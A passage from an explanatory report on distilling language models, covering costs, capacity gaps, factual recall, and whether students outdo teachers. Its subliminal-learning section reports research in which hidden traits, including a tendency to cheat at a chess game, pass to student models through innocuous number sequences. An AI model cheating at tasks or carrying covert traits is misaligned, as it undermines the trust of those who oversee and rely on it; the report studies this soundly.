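| Student before | 84.6% | 18,675 |
| Teacher | 88.7% | 6,248 |
| Student after | 89.5% | mostly 5,500 to 6,700 |

The student's answers shrank to about a third of their former length, with most of the reduction coming after the first update. Computation per token stayed about the same, so computation per attempt fell by about two thirds, and probably slightly more because attention takes less work in a shorter text. This saving is smaller than the one from replacing R1 with its 7B student, but it came with no loss of accuracy.

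However, the student is no cheaper to run than its teacher, which is the same size and already wrote short answers. Distillation copied a saving that RL had produced. This is useful if the developer wants the shorter reasoning in a model that has other training the teacher lacks. The test covered one model and one kind of problem, so it doesn't show how well the method works on others.

Students can also pick up wordiness from their teachers. A student that learned to imitate the wordier of the two teachers in *Compress-Distill* would probably cost about three times as much per attempt as one that learned to imitate the other, for as long as it was in use.

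### Written instructions instead of new parameters

Yuan, Li and Gonzalez (2026), in *D-Skill*, stretch the idea of distillation further by leaving the student's parameters alone. Their method has three steps:

1. The teacher and the student each attempt the same set of tasks.
2. A third model compares the two records of each task and writes up to three lessons. Some describe where the student should act more like the teacher, and others describe shared habits worth keeping.
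3. The same model merges the lessons into one document, which the student reads before each new task.

The cost comparison used GPT-5.6 Terra as the teacher and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna as the student, both from OpenAI. SpreadsheetBench Verified contains spreadsheet-editing tasks, and ALFWorld contains household tasks in a text-based game. The teacher's costs are calculated from the reported ratios of 8.3 and 5.7.

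| Model | Spreadsheet score | Cost per task | ALFWorld score | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna alone | 25.3 | slightly below the next row | 55.2 | slightly below the next row |
| Luna with the document | 69.7 | 0.35 cents | 83.1 | 2.0 cents |
| Terra | 78.5 | 2.9 cents | 84.7 | 11.4 cents |

Luna with the document was about 7.4 times cheaper per solved task than Terra on spreadsheets and 5.6 times cheaper on ALFWorld. Writing the spreadsheet document cost $3.28, which the developer recovers through the lower price after about 130 tasks. If the developer also has to pay for the sample attempts, breaking even takes about 250 tasks.

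The method doesn't change Luna's price per token. It saves money because Luna was already cheaper than Terra, and the document given to Luna makes it good enough to use. It also helped that Yuan and colleagues gave Terra, the teacher, a ready-made document of instructions to widen the gap between the models. Part of what Luna learned may therefore have been advice from that document, although they removed the document itself from the records before the comparison.

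They also fine-tuned an open student, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on attempts by another teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. After one pass through the data, the fine-tuned student scored at most 55.5 on the spreadsheet tasks, compared with 75.5 with the document. Further passes raised the fine-tuned score to as much as 72.3. On ALFWorld, the best fine-tuned version eventually scored 86.6, compared with 82.5 with the document. Instructions can improve planning, checking and tool use, but Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that instructions can't supply an ability the student lacks, such as deeper calculation.

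### What laboratories charge for small models

Published prices are available for many more models than these experiments covered, but developers often don't say how they trained their small models. Epoch AI, a research institute, collected prices and scores up to early 2025. The table combines some of these figures with the result for Terra and Luna. Chatbot Arena ratings are based on people's preferences between answers.

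| Larger and smaller model | Price of each | Score of each | Was the smaller one distilled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash (May 2024) | $2.19 and $0.13 per million tokens | MMLU: 86 and 79 | Yes, disclosed |
| Meta: Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B | $0.10 and $0.08 per million tokens | MMLU: 71 and 64 | Yes, disclosed, along with pruning |
| OpenAI: GPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-4o mini | $7.50 and $0.26 per million tokens | MATH-500: 79 and 79 | Unknown |
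| Anthropic: Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku | $6.00 and $0.50 per million tokens | Chatbot Arena: 1,201 and 1,179 | Unknown |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna (2026) | 2.9 and 0.35 cents per spreadsheet task | 78.5 and 69.7, both with instructions | Unknown |

Most of these models are old by 2026 standards, but they show why a price gap is poor evidence of distillation. GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4o on MATH-500 at a 29th of the price, a wider gap than the one between Google's two models. OpenAI and Anthropic have good reason to distill their small models, since they own strong teachers and training a student takes comparatively little compute. That they do so is only an inference, and a developer could also offer a low price through better data, a more efficient architecture or a smaller profit margin.

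Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, less than for Opus 5. It also claims that Opus 5.5 performs like Claude Fable 5.1 on many tasks, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*. Neither the price nor the claim shows whether Opus 5.5 is a smaller model or how Anthropic trained it.

Developers of open models publish more about their methods, and some, including Alibaba with Qwen3, disclose that they distilled their smaller models from larger ones. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of November 2025, open models made up most of the low- and middle-priced models with the best GPQA score for their cost, though closed models had the highest scores.

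### How fast prices are falling

Studies of AI prices disagree widely because they measure different things. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that reached a fixed score. Its 2026 report, *The Plunging Price of Thought*, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, uses the cost of a whole task, which also depends on the number of tokens used, as Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains. Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running an entire benchmark, which also accounts for the number of tokens. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used list prices across the market to estimate how much prices fell for models of equal capability.

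| Study | Measure | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Lowest price per token for a fixed score | Up to early 2025 | 9 to 900 times |
| Emberson and Roodman | Lowest cost per task for a fixed score | Since 2023 | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark cost for a fixed score, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu | List price per token at equal capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times, or 40% |

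The first three rows describe what a customer could save by always switching to the cheapest adequate model, which few customers do. When Gundlach and colleagues included models that were not the best value, prices fell only about half as fast. Zhu's estimate is nearer to what the market as a whole charged, but it ranges from 29% to 59% a year depending on how he measures capability. All of the fall in his main estimate came in 2025. Prices at equal capability showed no clear change in the first seven months of 2026.

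Zhu could not establish that the cost of completing a task had fallen. He had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used, taken in the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. His data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's report, so his result neither supports nor contradicts theirs.

Emberson and Roodman's most striking example is the fall in the cost of scoring about 81% on GPQA Diamond. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 reached that score at 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, Luna reached it at 0.04 cents, about 725 times less. Some developers may train their models specifically for such tests, so the cost of ordinary work may not have fallen as much.

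The cost of running the most capable models has risen at the same time. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it grew by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models got larger and wrote longer reasoning traces. Customers who always want the newest model can therefore face larger bills even as a given level of ability gets cheaper.

### Why distillation's share is unknown

Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* credits the fall in prices partly to distillation and quantization, but it gives no figure for either. None of the price studies gives one for distillation.

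Gundlach and colleagues come closest to isolating distillation's effect on prices. They looked only at open models, because any company can host these and competition should keep profit margins thin, and then divided out the falling price of hardware. Prices still fell about threefold a year, which they attribute to algorithmic progress. That category includes distillation, better training data and mixture-of-experts designs, so distillation accounts for an unknown part of the decline.

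The other parts may be large. R1's mixture-of-experts design cuts its operations per token by a factor of 18 compared with using all its parameters. Replacing R1 with its 7B student cuts them by another factor of five but substantially reduces ability. Among the open models that Gundlach and colleagues compared, mixture-of-experts models dominated the more accurate part of the range, though they were often newer and may have had other advantages.

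In Zhu's data, GPT-4.1 nano accounted for 66% of the fall in prices in May 2025, and GPT-4.1 mini for 33%. In September, GPT-5 nano accounted for 43% of that month's fall and GPT-5 mini for 21%. All four are small models from OpenAI, which also has much larger ones. If OpenAI distilled them, distillation may have contributed a great deal to the decline that Zhu measured. If it trained them directly, the decline would instead be evidence for better training data or architectures.

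Even when a developer discloses that a model was distilled, it is hard to tell how much distillation lowered its price. In Epoch AI's data, the price of matching GPT-3.5 on MMLU fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. One step in that decline was from Claude 3 Haiku at 50 cents to the distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash at 13 cents. But the two models came from different companies, which used different chips and may have accepted different profit margins.

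Competition affects prices too. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze prices within six weeks in 2026. Competition may also explain why costs fall fastest for the highest and newest benchmark scores, which looks like an effect of distillation. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of the highest GPQA scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest, and suggest that developers may distill the more capable models more often. Emberson and Roodman found that costs fell by 66% a quarter when a score was new and by 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest, but did not test, that this may be because the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up. If so, as Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out,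 the cost of producing answers may be falling more slowly than their price.

To isolate what distillation saves, a developer would have to train the same small model with and without a teacher and compare what each costs to run at equal ability. Google's Gemma 2 experiments allow a rough comparison, since a distilled 400M model matched a directly trained 1B model with 40% as many operations per token. That figure applies only to very small models trained on a fixed amount of text. Market prices don't allow this comparison because developers rarely sell an undistilled version of the same model.

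## What a small student fails to learn

A small student saves money only on work it can do. How far it falls short of its teacher depends on the kind of work and on the teacher. A very strong teacher can produce a worse small student than a weaker teacher would, an effect called the capacity gap.

### Why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student

Fine-tuning lowers the loss on every token of the teacher's text, whether or not the student can do the reasoning behind it. Suppose a teacher calculates a negative length and then writes "Wait, that can't be right." A large student may learn to check for impossible values, but a small one can lower its loss just by writing "Wait" more often, and may then repeat the same mistake.

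Long traces also give a weak student more chances to make a mistake, and the extra steps help only if the student can use them to find and fix its mistakes. Training on these traces changes the parameters that supported the student's own, simpler way of solving the problem. Busbridge and colleagues' scaling law for logit distillation includes a term for the same effect.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, measured the gap by training ten student models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. One comparison was between short traces from an ordinary Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, which is the same size. The other was between solutions from ordinary Qwen models with 3 and 72 billion parameters. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

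| Qwen2.5 student | Short traces | Long traces | 3B teacher | 72B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| 1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| 7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| 14B | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| 32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

Short traces were better for students with up to 3B parameters, and long traces were better for every larger student. There is less evidence in favor of weaker teachers. The 3B teacher was clearly better only for the 0.5B student, and its lead with the 1.5B student was equivalent to about one AIME problem. The four Llama students showed the same pattern.

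Two other findings fit this explanation. The tokens whose ranking changed most in training were stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". Training on long traces also hurt a 1.5B model specialized in mathematics much less than a general model of the same size, so a student's prior training matters as well as its size. Li, Yue and colleagues propose mixing one long trace with every four short ones, which raised the 3B student's score to 45.9, higher than with either kind alone.

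### Comparing the student with its former self

The table above omits the students' scores before distillation. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) added them, using the same data and training settings, and found that most of the Qwen students had scored higher before distillation than after it. The original experiment had therefore mostly compared how much distillation harmed each student. The paper also attributed the success of one published remedy, presumably the mixing of traces, largely to settings that updated the student's parameters fewer times.

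They also objected that the original training set kept only problems both teachers had solved, which removed the hard ones that only the stronger teacher could solve. Their other objection was that the original study included students larger than their teacher, which nobody would train to save money.

Their own test used BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. They chose the 15 tasks on which the teachers, given a few examples in the prompt, beat the undistilled students by more than 30 percentage points on average. They used every problem that each teacher had solved.

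| Teachers compared | Tasks on which distillation reliably helped | Of these, tasks with a capacity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 14B and 72B | 11 | 8 |
| Short and long traces | 10 | 2 |

Kajitsuka and colleagues conclude that the capacity gap "does not consistently dominate". That is fair for long traces, but 8 of 11 tasks is a majority. The individual results are weak evidence either way, because most come from a single run on about 100 test questions. When the team repeated four of the tasks with three random seeds, no capacity gap was consistent across the seeds.

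When one teacher was much better than the other, its students did as well as or better than the other's at every size. Much of this advantage came from the better teacher supplying more training examples. On the two tasks where the advantage was clearest, that teacher had solved 1.3 to 1.8 times as many training problems, and its students' lead largely disappeared when both teachers supplied solutions to the same problems.

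A weaker teacher can therefore still be better for the very smallest students, but the effect is modest and irregular. The 3B limit for long traces isn't a general rule. DeepSeek's 1.5B student learned from long traces well enough to beat GPT-4o at mathematics, although it had 800,000 samples instead of 7,500 and started from a model specialized in mathematics. The most useful lesson is that a developer should test the student before distilling into it, because training on a few thousand solutions can make a modern instruction-tuned model worse.

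### Where matching the teacher's probabilities stops helping

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for the size at which logit distillation stops improving a student. They trained each Qwen3 model to match the probabilities of the next larger one, using reverse KL. They trained the mathematics students on grade-school word problems and tested them on the competition problems in OlympiadBench. They trained the programming students on 120 short exercises and tested them on the 164 in HumanEval.

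| Student | Teacher | OlympiadBench before | Change | HumanEval before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.7B | 21.2 | +4.3 | 33.5 | +3.7 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 36.8 | +2.6 | 57.9 | +2.4 |
| 4B | 8B | 48.0 | 0.0 | 73.8 | +1.8 |
| 8B | 14B | 49.9 | −1.0 | 82.9 | +0.6 |

The gains shrink as the models get larger. In mathematics they disappear by 4B parameters, though the 4B and 8B models still fail about half the Olympiad problems. In programming they range from six problems down to one.

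To find out why, they took 1,000 correct solutions, showed each student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a solution and had it write the rest. The 0.6B model reached the right answer 71% of the time, the 1.7B model 85% and the 4B model 92%. Nearly all the improvement came from the half of the solutions that the smallest model found hardest, where success rose from 48% with the 0.6B model to 85% with the 4B model. A correct solution can therefore teach a student poorly if the student can't continue it even from the middle. On these hard solutions, training toward the one recorded token also changed the smallest student in a noticeably different direction from training toward the teacher's full distribution. This difference almost vanished in the 4B model, so the full distribution could add less.

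The plateau at 4B has other possible causes. Li, Guo and colleagues ran each experiment once. They trained the two smaller students in full but used LoRA for the two larger ones, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. A 4B model may also have had little left to learn from grade-school problems. Alibaba had already distilled all five models from larger ones, so an 8B student and its 14B teacher had learned much of the same material. In Alibaba's experiment, an 8B student gained 19 points on AIME 2024 by learning to match a larger teacher on answers the student had generated. The audit shows that gains level off at 4B under one recipe, which used easy problems and teachers only slightly larger than their students.

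### How much passes over depends on the ability

The comparisons below use scores for R1 and its 7B student, reported by DeepSeek and by Guha and colleagues, and Xiaomi's results for its merged model. They also use two studies of narrower tasks. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (Chaganti, 2026) covers summarizing news, and *Can a Small Model Learn to Look Before It Leaps?* (2025) covers detecting false statements in generated text.

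| Ability | Student | Teacher | Student's score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 7B | R1 | 51.3 | 79.8 |
| The same exam a year later (AIME 2025) | 7B | R1 | 38.0 | 75 |
| Long web searches (BrowseComp) | MiMo-V2-Flash | Best specialist | 45.4 | 51.7 |
| Quality of news summaries | 0.6B | 8B | 75.1 | 88.6 |
| Faithfulness of news summaries | 0.6B | 8B | 73.1 | 95.7 |
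| Detecting false statements (HaluEval) | 7B | GPT-4o mini | 74.2 | 73.7 |

*Unfamiliar problems.* The 7B student reached 64% of R1's score on the 2024 exam, but only 51% on the exam held after the student's release. These figures are rough because each year has only 30 problems, but if the student had fully learned R1's methods, its score should not have dropped so much more than R1's.

*Long agentic tasks.* Xiaomi's student fell short of its specialists in web search, and a lack of parameters can't explain why, because the student is the same size as they are. A much smaller student would presumably do worse, but Xiaomi's figures can't show how much worse.

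*Narrow tasks.* The student wins in only one row, detecting false statements. It leads there by half a point of accuracy, but it is slightly behind its teacher on all three test sets when scored by F1, a measure that balances missed errors against false alarms. Still, a 7B model that only has to do one task can come very close to a good general model.

*Languages.* Evidence is scarce. Li, Guo and colleagues list other languages and tool use among the questions their audit leaves open. A small student would probably lose most in languages with little training text, because vocabulary and idiom have to be memorized item by item, but this is only a prediction.

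*Calibration.* A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that on-policy distillation raised accuracy but left students severely overconfident. In its setup, the teacher sees helpful information that the student won't have in use, so the student learns to sound as sure as a model that has it. Something similar could happen in ordinary distillation whenever the teacher knows a fact that the student doesn't. To correct the overconfidence, the paper replaces the confidence stated in the training text with the student's own success rate over repeated attempts. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) also finds that small models judge their own reliability poorly, but it uses on-policy distillation to improve this. Its teacher is a stronger model that has learned to commit only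 to claims it is likely to get right. Overconfidence therefore seems to come more from what the teacher demonstrates than from on-policy distillation itself.

### Better summaries that are no more faithful

In Chaganti's study, one average hid two quite different results. The teacher was DeepSeek's 8B distilled model. The student, Qwen3-0.6B, was trained on the teacher's final answers for 401 news articles, without the reasoning. Three AI judges then checked summaries of 93 other articles against the full text, using eight yes-or-no questions.

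| Model | Checks passed | Summaries judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, untuned | 56% | 70% |
| 0.6B, untuned, with two or three examples in the prompt | 70% | 83% |
| 0.6B, taught by the reasoning model | 75% | 73% |
| 0.6B, taught by an ordinary 8B Llama model | 57% | 78% |
| 8B reasoning teacher | 89% | 96% |

The student closed 58% of the gap to its teacher in overall quality but only 12% of the gap in faithfulness, a gain of about three articles. It improved most at giving a specific takeaway, which it did for 69% of articles, up from 38%. Training with a Llama teacher of the same size brought no overall improvement, so Chaganti credits the gain to the first teacher's reasoning training. The explanation may be simpler, since the Llama model's own summaries passed only 69% of the checks and so gave its students weaker examples to copy.

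On the 22 shortest articles, the distilled student's summaries were faithful 55% of the time, compared with 64% for the untuned model. The student had learned to write specific summaries, and when an article contained few specifics, it made some up. In one case it described a presidency as an "Obama-style conflict", which was not in the article. The size of this effect is uncertain because the subgroup is small and the judges were models. The prompted model in the second row is still a warning for developers, because with a few examples and no training it wrote more faithful summaries than any of the students.

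### Why facts need more parameters than procedures

A model that has learned the short calculation for finding a date's weekday can apply it to any date in history. But it has to memorize each person's birth date separately, because knowing a million of them doesn't help with the next. A birth date within a given century is one of about 36,500 dates, which takes about 15 bits to specify, so a million of them take about 15 million bits to store, however good the training is.

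Written reasoning widens the difference between how well a small model reasons and how well it recalls facts. The model can spread a hard calculation over thousands of tokens, doing only a little at each one, but no amount of writing will recover a fact that its parameters don't contain. A student too small to hold everything its teacher has learned must leave something out, and leaving out rare facts raises the loss least. Developers can make up for the missing facts by letting the model search a database or the web.

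*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) offers some direct evidence that further training can improve a small model's reasoning without improving its factual recall. A 1B OLMo-2 model that had completed only pretraining recalled facts as well as the finished 1B Instruct version but reasoned much worse. The 7B and 13B versions were better at both.

The same study distilled the 1B model during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses more selective data. This improved the model's reasoning but reduced its factual recall, compared with ordinary training on the same text. The larger teachers recalled more facts than the student, so gaps in their knowledge can't fully explain the loss. The loss can be avoided, since a moderate amount of distillation during pretraining could improve both abilities, and a modified method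 avoided the trade-off in mid-training.

R1's students fit this account only in part. The 7B student kept less of R1's ability on GPQA, which requires scientific knowledge, than on AIME. But it kept almost as little on LiveCodeBench, which tests programming, a largely procedural skill. A small model also has limited capacity for complicated procedures.

### The warning of 2023 and what reasoning traces changed

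Early in the history of chatbots, many developers fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that these students impressed human raters by copying ChatGPT's fluent, confident and well-organized style, but their answers were less accurate than ChatGPT's. Training on more examples brought the style closer. Students trained on a broad range of ChatGPT's answers got no better, and sometimes got worse, at Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. They did become less toxic, because ChatGPT's caution is partly a matter of style. Whether a student keeps its teacher's safeguards when outsiders distill it is a separate problem.

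The warning no longer holds for distillation in general. Training on DeepSeek's traces raised a 32B model's score on AIME from 27% or less to 72.6%, which imitating style alone could not do. The traces show the working as well as the conclusion, so the student can learn a procedure and apply it to new problems. The newer base models were also trained on far more mathematics than the ones developers used in 2023.

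The warning still holds up well for factual accuracy. Chaganti's student model wrote more like its teacher but was hardly more truthful. Even in mathematics, a student too small to learn well from its teacher's reasoning traces can learn to write "wait" without learning to make the correction that should follow.

### Traits that pass over unnoticed

A student can also learn things that nobody meant to teach it. Cloud and colleagues described the most surprising case in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual experiment:

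1. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A copy of the same base model, without the prompt about cats, trains on the numbers.
4. The experimenters ask this student for its favorite animal, and it answers "cat" far more often than before.

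Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed over when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Their theoretical explanation depends on shared starting parameters, and a simplified version is short. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the base model's by a small change Δ, and the matrix J describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about JΔ. If the student starts from the base model and takes a small training step toward those outputs, with squared error as the loss and a learning rate of η, its parameters move by

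η JᵀJΔ

The component of this step along the teacher's change is proportional to Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. So the student moves toward the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the training text is about. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, so this guarantee doesn't apply.

Later experiments show that a shared base makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings, and the Llama student in a few percent, compared with none in 1,000 before training.

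Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) distinguished between different meanings of "shared base" in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small Pythia models, mostly with 160 million parameters, and counted a run as a success if the student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median rise in probability among them |
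|---|---|---|
| The whole base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the data, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The preference also passed, weakly, between Pythia and OLMo models, which differ in architecture. With on-policy distillation, the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. In these runs, the teacher assigned probability to animal names even though the text contained none, and removing those names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer. A developer who filters only the text would miss this signal.

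Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the student's parameters instead of using LoRA, and that it often depended on giving the student the same system prompt in training and in use. A preference for wolves appeared in 50% of answers with the original prompt and in 13% without it, close to the untrained model's 9%. They call the effect a fragile artifact. It does depend on settings, but "artifact" is too strong, because Tang and colleagues produced the effect with full training, though in a very small model.

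A teacher can pass on skills and a tendency to cheat, as well as harmless preferences for animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a Qwen model to count letters, then trained a copy of the original model on this teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The copy's counting accuracy rose from 27% to 60%, compared with the teacher's 95%. In another experiment, a teacher inclined to cheat at a computer chess game wrote only numbers. Students trained on those numbers tried to cheat in 58% of games, up from 11%.

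Developers who merge specialists into one model often start all of them from the same base, which makes such transfer most likely. The risk is lower for DeepSeek's R1 students because they learned from a DeepSeek model's text but started from Qwen and Llama.

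## Whether a student can become better than its teacher

A student that imitates its teacher perfectly will be only as good as the teacher. This is the strongest reason to think that distillation just compresses existing ability, but it applies only when the student is trained on nothing but the teacher's ordinary output. Developers often add something else.

### Where perfect imitation ends

Trace distillation, like logit distillation, trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities exactly. With unlimited traces and enough parameters, the student with the lowest loss writes each possible solution as often as the teacher does. If the teacher solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, this student will too, and it will make the teacher's mistakes in the other 70%. A second round of imitation doesn't help, because the new student is trained to match the same probabilities.

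However, developers can improve the target that the student learns to imitate by letting the teacher try many times and keeping only its best answers, combining several teachers, or showing the teacher information that the student won't have. R1's AIME 2024 results in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* give an idea of how much the target can improve.

| Measure of R1's performance | Score | Problems out of 30 |
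|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 79.8% | 24 on average |
| Majority vote | 86.7% | 26 |
| Solved at least once in 64 attempts | 90.0% | 27 |

A student that always gave R1's majority answer on its first attempt would score seven points higher than R1, and one that always gave R1's best answer would score ten points higher. Both gains would come entirely from reliably giving answers that R1 already gives some of the time.

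### Selecting from many attempts

If the teacher solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one correct trace in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 16 attempts:

| Teacher's success rate | Chance of at least one correct trace | Average attempts per correct trace |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.7% | 3.3 |
| 1% | 15% | 100 |
| 0% | 0% | no number is enough |

For the first problem, a verifier almost always finds a correct trace. A student trained only on such traces could solve the problem every time, compared with the teacher's 30%. The second problem takes more compute, since it needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of finding a correct trace. This method can't solve the third, because a verifier can only select from the answers the teacher produces.

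DeepSeek produced a similar case when it fine-tuned V3-Base on selected traces from an intermediate checkpoint of the same size. The student scored 33.2% on LiveCodeBench's hard problems, compared with its teacher's 30.4%. They were about level on the medium problems, at 81.4% and 81.8%. The later RL stage, which produced R1, raised the student's scores to 34.4% on hard problems and 83.5% on medium ones. The student's lead over its teacher is small, and selection may not explain all of it because the training set also contained samples from other sources.

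The benefit of selecting correct solutions can also fail to carry over to new problems. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, had a 1.5B Qwen mathematics model attempt each of 7,500 training problems 256 times. They then fine-tuned the model on up to eight of its own correct solutions per problem, a form of self-distillation.

| Training of the 1.5B model | Training problems | New problems |
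|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 62.6% |
| Its own correct solutions | 74.7% | 63.4% |
| Correct solutions from its RL-trained version | 80.5% | 74.2% |
| RL | 80.9% | 74.8% |

The model got better at the problems it had practiced but hardly improved on others. Both sets of solutions were correct, so something else in them must explain the difference between the second and third rows. Kim and colleagues compared their length and their use of words such as "wait", but the RL model's solutions were not longer and contained fewer such words. One round of choosing among a model's own answers did not produce whatever feature explains the difference.

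Majority voting needs no verifier. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. In 64 attempts, the right answer gets about 26 votes and each wrong one about six, so the vote is almost always correct. A student trained on the winning answers would learn from much more accurate answers than the model usually gives. But if the model makes one particular mistake 45% of the time, that mistake will usually win the vote, and training will reinforce it. Voting therefore helps most when the model is already fairly good. On AIME 2024, it raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

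### Several teachers, or one that has a hint

Combining teachers can produce a student that is better overall than any of them. An ensemble is often more accurate than its members because their errors partly cancel out, so a single model that imitates the ensemble can beat each member. Merging RL-trained specialists instead lets the student learn each subject from the teacher that is best at it. Hugging Face describes a variant in GLM-5, where an earlier checkpoint of the same model serves as the teacher and restores abilities lost during later stages of RL.

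The teacher can even be the student itself with extra information. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its coding model Composer 2.5 partly in this way. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a model that calls a tool that doesn't exist:

1. During a long task, the model calls the missing tool, gets an error message and carries on. One error among hundreds of calls barely affects the final reward.
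2. The training software inserts a hint before the faulty call, such as a list of the available tools.
3. The same model reads the text with the hint and computes new probabilities for that turn. The missing tool becomes less probable and a valid one more probable.
4. An on-policy distillation loss moves the probabilities of the model without the hint toward these new ones, for that turn only. RL on the whole task continues alongside.

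The teacher has the same parameters as the student, but it makes a better choice because the hint lists the available tools. After training, the model should make that choice without the hint. Cursor used the method for several behaviors, including coding style and communication, but doesn't report how much it contributed to Composer's overall improvement.

The compression argument doesn't apply here, because the hint adds information that was not in the teacher's parameters. But the hint can't add a skill that the model lacks even with it. Zhang and colleagues found that hints can also make a student overconfident.

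### When incomplete copying helps

A student can also outperform its teacher by not copying some of the teacher's errors. In 2018, Furlanello and colleagues trained "born-again networks", students that had the same architecture as their teachers and were no larger. These students outperformed their teachers in image classification and language modeling.

One explanation is regularization, which restricts a model so that it fits the general pattern in its data and not the noise. In 2020, Mobahi and colleagues analyzed repeated self-distillation this way, with each new model trained on the previous model's predictions. Ridge regression, a simple method that shrinks its estimates toward zero, shows the effect. It multiplies each component of the training labels by d / (d + c), where d measures how strongly the model's structure favors that component and c sets the strength of the shrinkage.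 For example, c could be 1, with d = 20 for a real pattern and d = 0.5 for noise.

| Model | Share of the pattern kept | Share of the noise kept |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 95% | 33% |
| First student | 91% | 11% |
| Tenth model in the series | 61% | 0.002% |

The first student loses a little of the pattern and two thirds of the remaining noise, so its predictions are probably better than the teacher's. By the tenth model, almost no noise is left, and training mostly erodes the pattern. Self-distillation can therefore improve predictions for a round or two, but not steadily.

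Language models show a similar limited effect. In Lu and Liu's experiments, a student distilled from a teacher of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, had 1% lower perplexity than a student trained directly. Busbridge and colleagues found that students larger than a weak teacher could reach a lower loss than the teacher. When they varied the amount of text from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens, they found that with enough text the student's loss rose again until it matched the teacher's.

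The later rise occurs because a larger student can represent everything its teacher does, and with enough examples it learns to do so, errors included. Busbridge and colleagues don't explain why the student was better than its teacher before that. Their scaling law can't represent this advantage, because it predicts the student's loss by adding only positive terms to the teacher's loss. The experiment supports the compression argument in the long run, since the student's advantage disappeared once it had copied the teacher closely enough.

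### Alternating search and distillation

The gains from selection can accumulate if the improved student becomes the next teacher. The cycle has three steps:

1. The model uses extra computation to find better answers than it normally gives, for example by making many attempts or searching through possible next steps.
2. The model trains on the better answers until it can produce them with little or no search.
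3. The search starts again from the improved model.

Suppose this training raises the success rate on a hard problem from 1% to 5%, because the problem resembles others the model has learned to solve. The chance of finding a correct trace in 16 attempts then rises from 15% to 56%. Problems that needed too many attempts in the first round can therefore supply training data in the second.

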